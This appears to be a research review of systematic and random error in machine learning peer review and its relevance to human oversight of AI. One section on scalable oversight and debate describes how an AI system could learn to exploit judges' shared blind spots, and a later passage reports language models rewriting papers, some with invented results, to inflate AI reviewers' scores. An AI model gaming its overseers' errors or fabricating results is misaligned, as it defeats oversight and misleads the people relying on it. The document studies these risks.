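# Systematic and random error in expert judgments of machine learning claims

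## Random error, shared error and why oversight depends on the difference

Machine learning researchers regularly have to decide whether a technical claim is true. They review conference papers, compare research proposals, predict the results of experiments and, increasingly, check research that AI systems have written. Some of their mistakes are particular to one person on one day, and these mostly cancel out when many people's judgments of the same thing are averaged. Other mistakes are common to nearly everyone in the field, so averaging does not remove them.

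A typical claim is "method A beats method B on this benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and B is the baseline, the existing method that the new one is compared with. Suppose four reviewers accept a paper making this claim, but the claim is false because B does just as well when set up properly. One reviewer may have skimmed a table and missed that the authors ran A on a larger model. Perhaps all four are lenient and rate every paper a bit higher than its evidence deserves. Or perhaps the authors spent weeks tuning A's settings and an afternoon tuning B's, and none of the four asked about it because people in that subfield never ask. Four more reviewers would probably notice the larger model. They would not correct the leniency, and they would also miss the uneven tuning if they had trained in the same places.

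### Who the judges are

A judge here is a person with research training in machine learning who decides whether a technical claim, paper or proposal is sound. Much of the evidence about judges comes from peer review at the field's big conferences. For 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wants reviewers with research experience equivalent to a second-year graduate student's and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. It aims to give each reviewer five or six submissions. Area chairs, who manage the review of a batch of papers, need at least the seniority of a junior professor or the industry equivalent. They check that every paper gets four qualified reviewers and at least three good reviews.

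On the review form for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers write comments and score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only part of the review concerns truth. Under quality, reviewers judge whether the work is technically sound and whether theory or experiments support its claims. Significance and originality are closer to taste, and two reviewers who disagree about them may both have good reasons. The overall score combines all these judgments, so a gap between two overall scores does not always mean that a reviewer made an error.

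A reviewer can do all this without checking much. A confidence score of 3 means "fairly confident", and a reviewer who chooses it concedes that they did not carefully check the math or other details. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors can put their code. A reviewer who follows the rules can therefore accept the claim about A and B without seeing how the authors tuned B.

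After the authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers read the reply and one another's reviews, discuss the paper, and may change their scores. The area chair then writes a meta-review with a recommendation. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, checks that the recommendations follow consistent standards and takes difficult cases to the program chairs, who run the conference. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says that area chairs' judgment about how to combine reviews "largely determines our program". ICML tells area chairs to consider the content of the reviews and not just the average score. But a NeurIPS area chair who wants to overrule a unanimous panel must write a justification as thorough as a full review, and the conference tells reviewers that this happens only rarely. The area chair is a decent safeguard against one careless reviewer but a weaker one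 against a mistake that all the reviewers share.

Adding reviewers also takes a lot of work. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and describes finding enough reviewers and area chairs as a challenge. At four reviews per paper, the 2025 submissions would need more than 86,000 reviews, so it would be useful to know how much another review per paper would help.

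### Three parts of a judge's error

Suppose judges rate, on a ten-point scale, how well a paper's evidence supports its claim. Suppose also that each paper has a correct rating, which somebody could establish independently of the judges, for instance by running the experiment again with B properly tuned. The usual name for such an independent answer is ground truth. One judge's rating of one paper is then a sum:

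rating = truth + constant bias + shared item error + individual noise

Constant bias, written b, has the same size and direction on every item. General leniency is the obvious case.

Shared item error is a mistake that most judges make on the same item. The badly tuned baseline is one example. Another is bias against unfashionable subjects. NeurIPS warns area chairs that reviewers often treat these subjects unfairly, which favors mainstream work. If judges mark unfashionable papers down and fashionable ones up by the same amount, their ratings can be right on average even though nearly every paper is rated wrongly.

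Individual noise is the part of a judge's error that is independent of other judges' errors. Constant bias and shared item error together make up systematic error, which remains no matter how many similar judges a conference asks.

Now average the ratings of n judges on one paper. The constant bias sits in every rating, so the average contains all of it, and the same goes for the shared item error. The noise differs from judge to judge, so its variance shrinks in proportion to n. Let σ² be the variance of a single judge's error around b, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors on the same item. The shared item error then has variance ρσ² and the individual noise has variance (1−ρ)σ². Both average to zero over many items and are independent of each other, so the cross terms vanish on squaring, and the expected squared error of the panel's mean is

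b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Take b = 0.8, σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.2. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Judges (n) | Constant bias, b² | Shared item error, ρσ² | Individual noise, (1−ρ)σ²/n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| no limit | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.09 |

Going from one judge to four removes almost half of the expected squared error, lowering it to 1.54. Adding another 96 judges lowers it to about 1.11, and no number of judges can bring it below 1.09. If somebody measured the judges' shared leniency and subtracted it, four judges would have an expected squared error of 0.90, which is lower than any number of uncorrected judges could reach.

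Constant bias is the easier part of systematic error to correct, because subtracting the same amount from every score removes it. Often it does no harm even when left uncorrected. For example, a conference that accepts the top quarter of its papers gets the same list whether its reviewers are all lenient or all strict. Shared item error changes the order of the papers, and correcting it requires knowing the right answer for each paper.

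Yes-or-no verdicts can behave worse than averages, because adding judges can make the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose 60 percent of the judges in a field would wrongly believe the claim about A and B. A single judge picked at random is wrong 60 percent of the time. The majority verdict of a randomly picked five-judge panel is wrong about 68 percent of the time, and that of a 101-judge panel about 98 percent. The larger panel is more consistent because it more reliably reproduces the false belief most judges in the field hold.

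The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally alike and that the judges do not talk. Real reviewers discuss papers, and one forceful reviewer can lead the whole panel into a mistake that a separate panel might not make. So ρ depends on who the judges are and how they work. A conference could lower it by recruiting people with different training. Under the formula, this helps more than adding people with the same training.

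### Why designers of AI oversight ask which kind it is

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight of AI currently "bottoms out in human judgement". People rate a model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, treats "systematic human error" in those ratings as a research problem in its own right. In the *Cognitive Science* part of its research agenda, the institute lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots as possible causes. It asks how developers can design evaluation to keep the systematic error small. It assumes that someone could in theory establish the quality of a model's outputs, and that the model knows more about the task than the people rating it.

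That list is broader than systematic error as defined above. A prior peculiar to one rater is individual noise when there are many raters, and becomes systematic only if that rater makes all the judgments. The distinction matters for the remedies the institute wants to test, which include pooling several raters and giving more weight to confident ones. Pooling helps with noise, but weighting by confidence helps with shared item error only if raters are less confident about the items they get wrong together.

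Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. Most proposals break a hard question into easier ones that people can answer reliably. In debate, two AI systems argue, and a human judges a small part of the dispute. For example, the earlier claim about A and B might be the conclusion of a long AI-written paper. One system defends the claim and the other attacks it. They narrow the dispute step by step, perhaps to whether B was tried with a reasonable range of settings, and a person answers only that question. This answer is a leaf judgment, which is a human answer to one small question at the end of a chain or tree of progressively smaller questions.

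Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare debate with an ideal procedure that would be impossible to run in practice. It would expand every possible argument and counterargument into a tree and ask a judge, or a simulation of one, for an answer at every leaf. A real debate follows a single path through that tree, but if the debaters are good enough, its outcome should match what the full tree would have given. The result therefore depends on the answers at the leaves. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in those answers to "wash out over the course of training" and worry only about systematic ones.

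Training uses many judgments, so errors that favor the true side in some and the false side in others give a system nothing consistent to learn from. But if judges always believe that default settings are good enough for a baseline, a system is rewarded every time it defends an unfair comparison on those grounds. Equal leniency toward both debaters would cancel, since the judge only has to pick a winner. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction. An oversight procedure can average out random error by asking often enough, but to get around systematic error it has to find different questions to ask. The post models systematic error with a judge who is wrong on a small, unknown fraction of questions.

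Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* also lists noisy oversight and systematically wrong oversight as separate difficulties. It compares the second to a bright student taking tests from a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn which flawed answers the teacher marks as correct and give those.

Buhl and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that systematic error will be limited when experts judge AI research. They expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in this domain, though they also expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their argument to secure. A year later, three of the four were more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research on making AI safe is full of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Breaking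 such a task into parts still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far that holds. They also worry about combining the results for each part. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe can look like strong evidence even when all ten rest on one assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues include human reviewers' shared biases among the causes of such hidden dependence.

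In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues start from the premise that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight. How much of this applies to trained researchers judging claims in their own field is an empirical question.

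### What different studies can detect

The sum above also determines what researchers can learn from each way of studying judges. If two judges rate the same paper independently and one rating is subtracted from the other, the truth, the constant bias and the shared item error all cancel. Only the two judges' noise is left, and the variance of the difference is 2(1−ρ)σ², or 3.6 in the worked example. A consistency experiment, in which two separate committees review the same submissions, uses the same method. It measures individual noise plus any errors that arise from discussion within each committee. Researchers cannot tell from repeated judgments alone whether judges who agree perfectly are right or all wrong in the same way.

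Researchers can also change a cue that should make no difference, such as the name on a paper, and randomly assign judges to see different versions. A gap between the average ratings is then a bias, because the evidence in the paper stayed the same. This method works without ground truth, but it detects only bias from the cue they changed. It also doesn't show whether the judges are overrating the paper with the famous name or underrating the one with the unknown name.

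Researchers can detect shared item error only by comparing ratings with the true answer. If they subtract the true answer from each rating and average over many judges, the result is the constant bias plus the shared error on that item. To know the true answer, they can plant an error in a paper, or ask judges to predict the result of an experiment and then run it. They can also learn it after the fact by rerunning a published comparison, or from the later history of a field, once people have worked out that everyone was mistaken.

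Telling the two kinds of error apart requires several judges on the same item, as well as ground truth. If a hundred judges each read a different flawed paper and 60 miss the flaw, those 60 flaws might be invisible to everybody, or each judge might have had a 60 percent chance of missing any flaw. A second and third reader for each paper would catch none of the 60 missed flaws in the first case and most of them in the second.

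Shi and colleagues collected at least three ratings for every item and used only datasets in which at least 90 percent of the reference answers were correct, although their raters were paid online workers, not machine learning researchers. Up to 10 percent of the reference answers in a dataset could still be wrong, and a wrong reference answer makes all the judges who got the item right appear to share an error. A more serious limit is that ground truth is easiest to get where people need the least help. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the answers can be checked, but concede that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

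## Reviewing the same papers twice

NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees independently review the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions. Both times, the committees reached opposite decisions on roughly a quarter of these papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### The two experiments

For the 2014 conference, the program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random for review by two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the expertise to cover every subject. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, and authors answered the two sets of reviews separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed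 on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 percent. Before seeing the results, Cortes had guessed 25 percent and Lawrence 20 percent.

By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They gave each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. Unlike the area chairs in 2014, the committees did not know that any paper had a second copy. The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out.

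| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate, a | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both chose at random, 2a(1−a) | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not match | 49.4% | 50.6% |

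The random figure is the disagreement expected if each committee accepted a fraction a of the papers by lottery. The first would accept a given paper and the second reject it with probability a(1−a), and the reverse is equally likely, so they would disagree on 2a(1−a) of the papers. In 2021 that would have been 35.1 percent. The real committees disagreed on 23.0 percent, which puts them about a third of the way from a lottery to perfect agreement. The 2014 committees were at about the same point.

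The 23 percent and the "about half" describe the same 203 papers, which one 2021 committee accepted and the other rejected. They were 23 percent of the papers reviewed twice, most of which both committees rejected, and about half of the two committees' 401 acceptances. If the committees had chosen papers by lottery, 77 percent of acceptances would have gone to papers the other committee rejected. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9 percent chance of being accepted by the other.

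The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that between 38 and 64 percent of accepted papers would be accepted again in a rerun. The 2021 result falls inside that range, so there is no sign that reviewing became more arbitrary as the conference grew. One flaw in the 2021 design could have inflated the disagreement slightly. Some authors put more effort into the copy with the better scores, and in 50 cases they replied only to that copy's reviewers. But only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so this can't explain much of the disagreement.

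### What the committees disagreed about

Two committees can disagree about a paper without either being wrong, because many papers sit near the acceptance line. Area chairs could mark decisions that might have gone the other way. If disagreements involving such decisions count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0 to 16.0 percent. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of responses, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee had been right.

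Some of the disagreements were about matters of fact, where one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or a close earlier paper that the other committee missed. The program chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they thought each had a fatal flaw. A second panel clearly helps in such cases, although the survey doesn't include a count of them among the 203 papers.

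For 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee all agreed, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. A program chair who saw only one of the committees would have had no reason to doubt its decision.

The committees agreed even less when picking the best papers. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is 8 percent better than chance. Area chairs consider things like broad interest when they make these choices, so taste probably matters more here than in the decision to accept.

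### How much of a score other reviewers share

Cortes and Lawrence went back to the roughly 6,000 review scores from 2014 to find where the inconsistency came from. They modeled reviewer j's score for paper i as

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the part common to everyone who reviews paper i, bⱼ is how generous reviewer j is generally, and εᵢⱼ is reviewer j's particular opinion of paper i. On the ten-point scale, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variance was therefore opinion that other reviewers did not share.

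Cortes and Lawrence call fᵢ the paper's "objective quality", but the model identifies only the part of the scores that reviewers share, which in the terms of the previous section is truth plus shared item error. The generosity term bⱼ differs between reviewers, so it counts as individual noise rather than constant bias. Constant bias would raise the average of all the scores, and the model cannot separate that effect from the papers being better overall.

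The estimate that reviewers share half of the variation in their scores may also be too high. If it were right, the average scores of two three-person panels should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as close to their model's prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for two single reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 between panels of three implies a correlation of about 0.29 between single reviewers. In 2021, panels usually had four members and their average scores correlated at 0.586, which implies about 0.26. By this calculation, roughly 70 percent of the variation in one reviewer's score would not be shared with a reviewer on another panel.

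The 2021 calculation comes from *The Review Lottery*, in which Huang (2026) tried to estimate the noise without duplicate committees. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Huang took 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 and split the variation in scores much as Cortes and Lawrence had. The common part made up 38 to 58 percent of the variation, depending on the year. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and converted their scores into decisions with a rule fitted to ICLR's real ones. When the simulated committees had as many reviewers as ICLR used each year, they disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers.

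Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment. Authors had withdrawn 118 of the 882 papers after the first reviews, and the real committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of the remaining papers. The simulated committees disagreed on 21.9 percent with four reviewers each. With three reviewers they disagreed on 24.0 percent, which is within the margin of error. So the simulation probably makes reviewing look more consistent than it is.

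One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores are the final ones, recorded after reviewers have read each other's comments. The model therefore counts any agreement they reached in discussion as quality of the paper. Huang cites a study in which disagreement among a paper's own reviewers fell by about 9 or 10 percent after the authors replied. Discussion doesn't seem to bring separate committees closer to agreement. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Another possible reason is randomness in area chairs' decisions. Adding it to the simulation raises the disagreement to 25.7 percent, close to the real figure.

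Even a rough simulation is useful for judging how much an extra reviewer helps. For ICLR 2025, it gives 30.3 percent disagreement with two reviewers per paper, 26.7 percent with three and 24.2 percent with four, so the fourth reviewer reduces disagreement less than the third. Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement from 2017 to 2025, while submissions grew about 24-fold.

### Why committees with the same blind spot agree

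Suppose a paper has a serious flaw, and each of two committees independently notices it with probability p. The committees will disagree about the flaw with probability 2p(1−p), which is 9.5 percent whether p is 0.95 or 0.05. A field whose reviewers nearly always catch this kind of flaw would therefore get the same result in a consistency experiment as a field whose reviewers nearly always miss it.

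The experiments therefore set an upper bound on the committees' accuracy but no lower bound. In 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If the errors specific to each committee were independent, no fixed property of a paper, including whether its claims are true, can correlate with one committee's average score at more than the square root of 0.586, about 0.77.

Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree because both accept papers based on their number of references. They argue that it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones. A good paper of an unpopular kind then has some chance of getting in, whereas a consistent committee would reject it every time. Agreement can also hide biases about authors, such as the institutional bias an earlier study reported at ICLR, since two committees that both favor well-known institutions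 will tend to agree.

To compare the review scores with a standard outside the committees, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and (log) citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted an accepted paper's citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear writing reassures reviewers and attracts readers.

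Citations are weak evidence about whether reviewers judge claims correctly, because a paper's influence doesn't depend only on whether its claims are true. Looking only at accepted papers also leaves out the lower scores, which alone would weaken the correlation. The citations do suggest that reviewers' agreement in the upper range of scores doesn't reflect future influence.

### When the same score means different things

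Different research areas have mostly different reviewers, who may use the scale differently. If everyone in one area marks a point lower than reviewers elsewhere, a second committee from that area will do the same, and in a consistency experiment the low scores will look like a property of the papers. Within the area this is constant bias, but across the conference it changes the ranking and so acts as shared item error.

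Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, tested whether papers on different topics with the same average score had the same chance of acceptance, using 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They found that some of the differences in decisions on papers with equal scores follow the topic, though they would seem random to someone who looks only at the scores. Knowing a paper's topic improved their prediction of whether it was accepted, even after they accounted for its score and year. If topic made no difference, a pattern that strong would arise by chance about two or three times in a hundred, depending on the version of the test.

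The size of the effect is harder to estimate. For 2026 papers with an average score near 5, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. Some of this must be sampling error. If two topics each had 100 such papers and the same true acceptance rate of 40 percent, the observed gap would exceed 4.7 points half the time. Xu and colleagues also report a much larger gap at the same score, with acceptance rates of 52.6 percent for the five most successful topics and 6.6 percent for the five least successful. But these topics are the extremes out of 55, and the comparison pools six years during which the score a paper needed for acceptance fell.

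The data also can't show who is making the mistake, if anyone is. Area chairs may know that reviewers in some area score harshly and adjust for it, in which case the scores are biased and the decisions are better than they look. They may have read something in the written reviews that the scores leave out, or they may just prefer fashionable topics. Xu and colleagues suggest having reviewers from different areas score some of the same papers, so the conference can measure how their scales differ. This would help put scores from different areas on a common scale, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that reviewers in every area make.

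### Do human errors cancel where AI errors do not?

AI systems now write a good share of reviews, and one defense of them is that they are more consistent than people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) reply that consistency is the wrong goal. They argue that human biases and inconsistencies are spread over many reviewers with different expertise, so they partly cancel when a conference combines the reviews. Models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, so adding more AI reviewers would repeat the same errors.

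Their own score data allow a partial test. They had two models from late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.49. Scores from pairs of ICLR's official reviewers correlated at only 0.14 on the same papers and 0.18 across the whole conference. (These official reviews seem to include the 21 percent that a detector labeled as fully AI-written, since only the full set of reviews would yield as many pairs as Baumann and colleagues count.)

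So official reviewers have a lot of individual noise that averaging can remove. With a correlation of 0.18 between individual reviewers, the averages of two four-person panels would correlate at about 0.47, roughly the same as two single AI reviewers. This supports the part of the argument about inconsistency, but it doesn't show that human biases cancel, because a bias that most reviewers share would contribute to the 0.18 correlation.

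The 0.49 correlation between the models doesn't have to come from shared error either, since two accurate reviewers would also agree with each other. If the models agreed with each other, and people with each other, only because they were all tracking the same truth, AI and human scores should correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.15, which suggests that the models share something that people don't, or that people share something that the models don't. But 60 papers are too few to be confident, and the two models differed. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with human scores at the expected 0.26, while Claude's correlated at only 0.12.

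Baumann and colleagues also compared how well the two kinds of review predict ICLR's decisions, using 8,015 papers that had at least one review the detector labeled as AI-written and at least one other. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from unequal numbers of reviews. Among papers with at least two of each kind, it narrowed to 80 versus 75 percent. Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether a paper's claims are true, since a second committee would reverse about half of the acceptances.

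The texts of the reviews support the argument better. When Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions listed for the same paper, the AI reviews had an average similarity of 0.84 and the official ones 0.66, on a measure where 1 means the same content and wording. People seem to raise more varied objections, so a second person is more likely to add something than a second AI reviewer. But the AI reviewers all worked from one prompt, which would make them more alike than AI reviewers set up by different people.

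The most direct evidence of a shared AI error comes from an experiment in which language models rewrote the 60 papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers, without running new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each of the three AI reviewers tested raised more scores than it lowered. Some of the rewritten papers contained invented results. The evidence behind the papers had not improved, so the higher scores were a mistake, and the models tended to err in the same direction. Baumann and colleagues report no matching test with human reviewers, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better.

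## Changing what should not matter to a reviewer

Repeated reviews can't reveal a bias that both committees share, so researchers have also changed details irrelevant to a paper's merit, such as its authors' names, and compared the scores. Most of these changes moved scores in a consistent direction. The shifts were usually smaller than the noise in a single reviewer's score, but averaging scores does not remove them if every reviewer of a paper sees the same detail.

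### A note about an earlier rejection

Some conferences ask authors to declare whether another conference has rejected their paper. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests how this information affects reviewers. The participants were master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five top American universities, and each reviewed one of 19 machine learning papers that no conference had yet accepted. The first page of every paper carried a short author checklist, and for a random half of the reviewers it included a line stating that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The participants knew that they were competing for places as ICML reviewers, but not that the checklists differed.

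In the 133 usable reviews, reviewers who saw the line gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who did not, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 1.30. They also gave lower scores on the five-point scales. The difference was largest for quality, at 0.46 points, and smallest for originality, at 0.21 points, though the originality difference could be due to chance. The two groups were equally confident in their reviews.

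The variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014 imply that the individual noise in one score had a standard deviation of about 1.2, also on a ten-point scale. The 0.78-point shift is a bit under two-thirds of that. For any given paper, a reviewer who saw the line still gave a higher score than one who didn't 42 percent of the time, counting ties as half, so nobody could detect the bias from a single review. Averaging the scores of four reviewers would halve the noise to about 0.6, but the shift would still be 0.78 if all four saw the line.

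A real rejection carries some information. In the 2021 experiment by Beygelzimer and colleagues, when one committee had rejected a paper, the other was less likely than usual to accept it. A reviewer who is unsure about a paper might therefore reasonably mark it down for an earlier rejection. In the trial, though, Stelmakh and colleagues assigned the line at random, so it carried no information about the paper. A second committee is also most useful when it doesn't know the first one's decision, because if it defers to the first, the first committee's random error becomes an error that both share.

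The trial covers only novices, who are a sizable part of the reviewer pool. Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that about 35 percent of ICML 2020 reviewers were fairly junior and had nominated themselves. The participants weren't careless. The researchers invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to join ICML, where area chairs rated their work slightly above average. Whether senior reviewers would react to the line the same way is unknown.

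### Padded reviews and favorable reviews

Conferences also ask people to judge reviews, for instance when giving awards to the best reviewers. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone makes a review look better. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating the summary in other sections, pasting in the submission's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. 458 reviewers and area chairs, none of whom had handled the papers, each rated either the original or the padded version of one review.

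The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Padding had the largest effect on ratings of how fully the review covered the required aspects, which rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale. Ratings of whether the reviewer had supported their evaluations also rose, by 0.31, although the padding added no support.

Goldberg and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to these ratings as Cortes and Lawrence had fitted to paper scores. They estimated the individual noise in one rating at about 1.05 points, so the effect of the padding was about half as large.

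A larger bias appeared when authors rated the reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and raters who had not written the paper scored them within a point of each other. Authors rated the favorable review 1.41 points higher on average, which is more than the noise in one author's rating (about 1.1). The recommendations were not randomly assigned, and authors know their papers well, so they may sometimes be right that a negative review misread the work. But the other raters saw no comparable difference. Adding coauthors to the panel would not remove this bias, because they all want the paper accepted.

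### Citing the reviewer

In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied whether reviewers are kinder to papers that cite them, using data from ICML 2020 and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). The study is observational because researchers can't assign citations at random. Cited reviewers may know the subject better than uncited ones, be more senior or be more likely to have asked for the paper. Stelmakh and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and compared cited and uncited reviewers of the same submission so that differences in quality between papers would cancel.

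Justified complaints could also confound the result. A reviewer may mark a paper down because it ignores their own relevant work, which would make cited reviewers look generous by comparison. The researchers checked by hand and found only three such complaints among the 110 EC reviews that flagged missing work, and three among the 63 ICML reviews they checked.

At EC, cited reviewers scored papers 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.40). ICML used a six-point scale, and a linear model of 1,031 papers there gives a difference of 0.16 (0.05 to 0.27), but it does not remove the effect of the justified complaints. A comparison of closely matched ICML reviewers gives 0.42 (0.10 to 0.73), but it covers only 60 papers. An effect between about 0.1 and 0.3 would fit both ICML estimates.

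That is small compared with the noise in reviewers' scores. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, report that the initial scores different reviewers gave the same ICML 2020 paper had a standard deviation of about 1.1. This figure is probably a little high for the whole conference, because they left out papers on which all the reviewers agreed.

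The main doubt is whether the citation itself causes the higher score. A cited reviewer may simply like the paper's approach. The study's measures of expertise cover how well reviewers know a subject, but not whether they favor a paper's approach to it. In either case, the error is mostly individual noise, because another panel would contain different cited reviewers. It could become a shared error in a small subfield where a paper cites nearly everyone qualified to review it.

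### Showing reviewers who wrote the paper

Reviewers know who the authors are in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran both at once at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They then predicted whether a reviewer who knew the names would give a positive score, using the blind reviewers' average score as a measure of the paper's quality.

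A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive score by 1.63, an author from a top university by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. An author from one of those companies would therefore raise a 30 percent chance of a positive score to 47 percent. Papers with a female author had 0.78 times the odds of other papers. That difference could be chance, but it is statistically significant when combined with the results of earlier experiments.

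Knowing the names changed which papers reviewers preferred, but it did not make them noticeably more lenient or strict overall. The average score was −2.07 with names and −1.90 without, on a scale from −6 to 6. This makes the effect a shared item error rather than a constant bias, and a conference that compared only average scores would miss it.

However, Tomkins and colleagues' statistical test may exaggerate the effect. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) argues that the test can report a bias where none exists. Suppose papers from top companies really are better on average. Two blind scores measure quality only roughly, so among papers with the same average blind score, those from top companies will tend to be a bit better. Reviewers who can see the names will then score these papers higher even if they ignore the names. In simulations without any bias,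 a test that should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time could do so half the time or more.

The objection matters here because two blind reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38. But noise in the blind scores probably doesn't explain the whole result, because that would require large differences in quality between the groups of papers. By a rough calculation from that correlation, top-university papers would have to be better than the rest by about 0.7 standard deviations of the blind average to produce the effect without bias, and top-company papers by about 1.1.

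A second problem is that reviewers first bid on the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid on 22 percent fewer papers and favored top institutions. Some reviewers of famous authors' papers may therefore have already been keen on the work. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh don't claim to have shown that the bias is absent.

Tomkins and colleagues estimate that the names had the same effect as raising a paper's quality by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations of the blind average. The individual noise in one reviewer's score is about 0.95 on the same scale. The names therefore mattered at most about as much as that noise, and less if the objection is partly right.

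They also describe a trial at an orthopedics journal that avoided comparing different papers by sending every reviewer the same invented manuscript. Its listed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, but only some reviewers could see their names. Of the 119 people who completed the review, those who could see the names were significantly more favorable to the manuscript.

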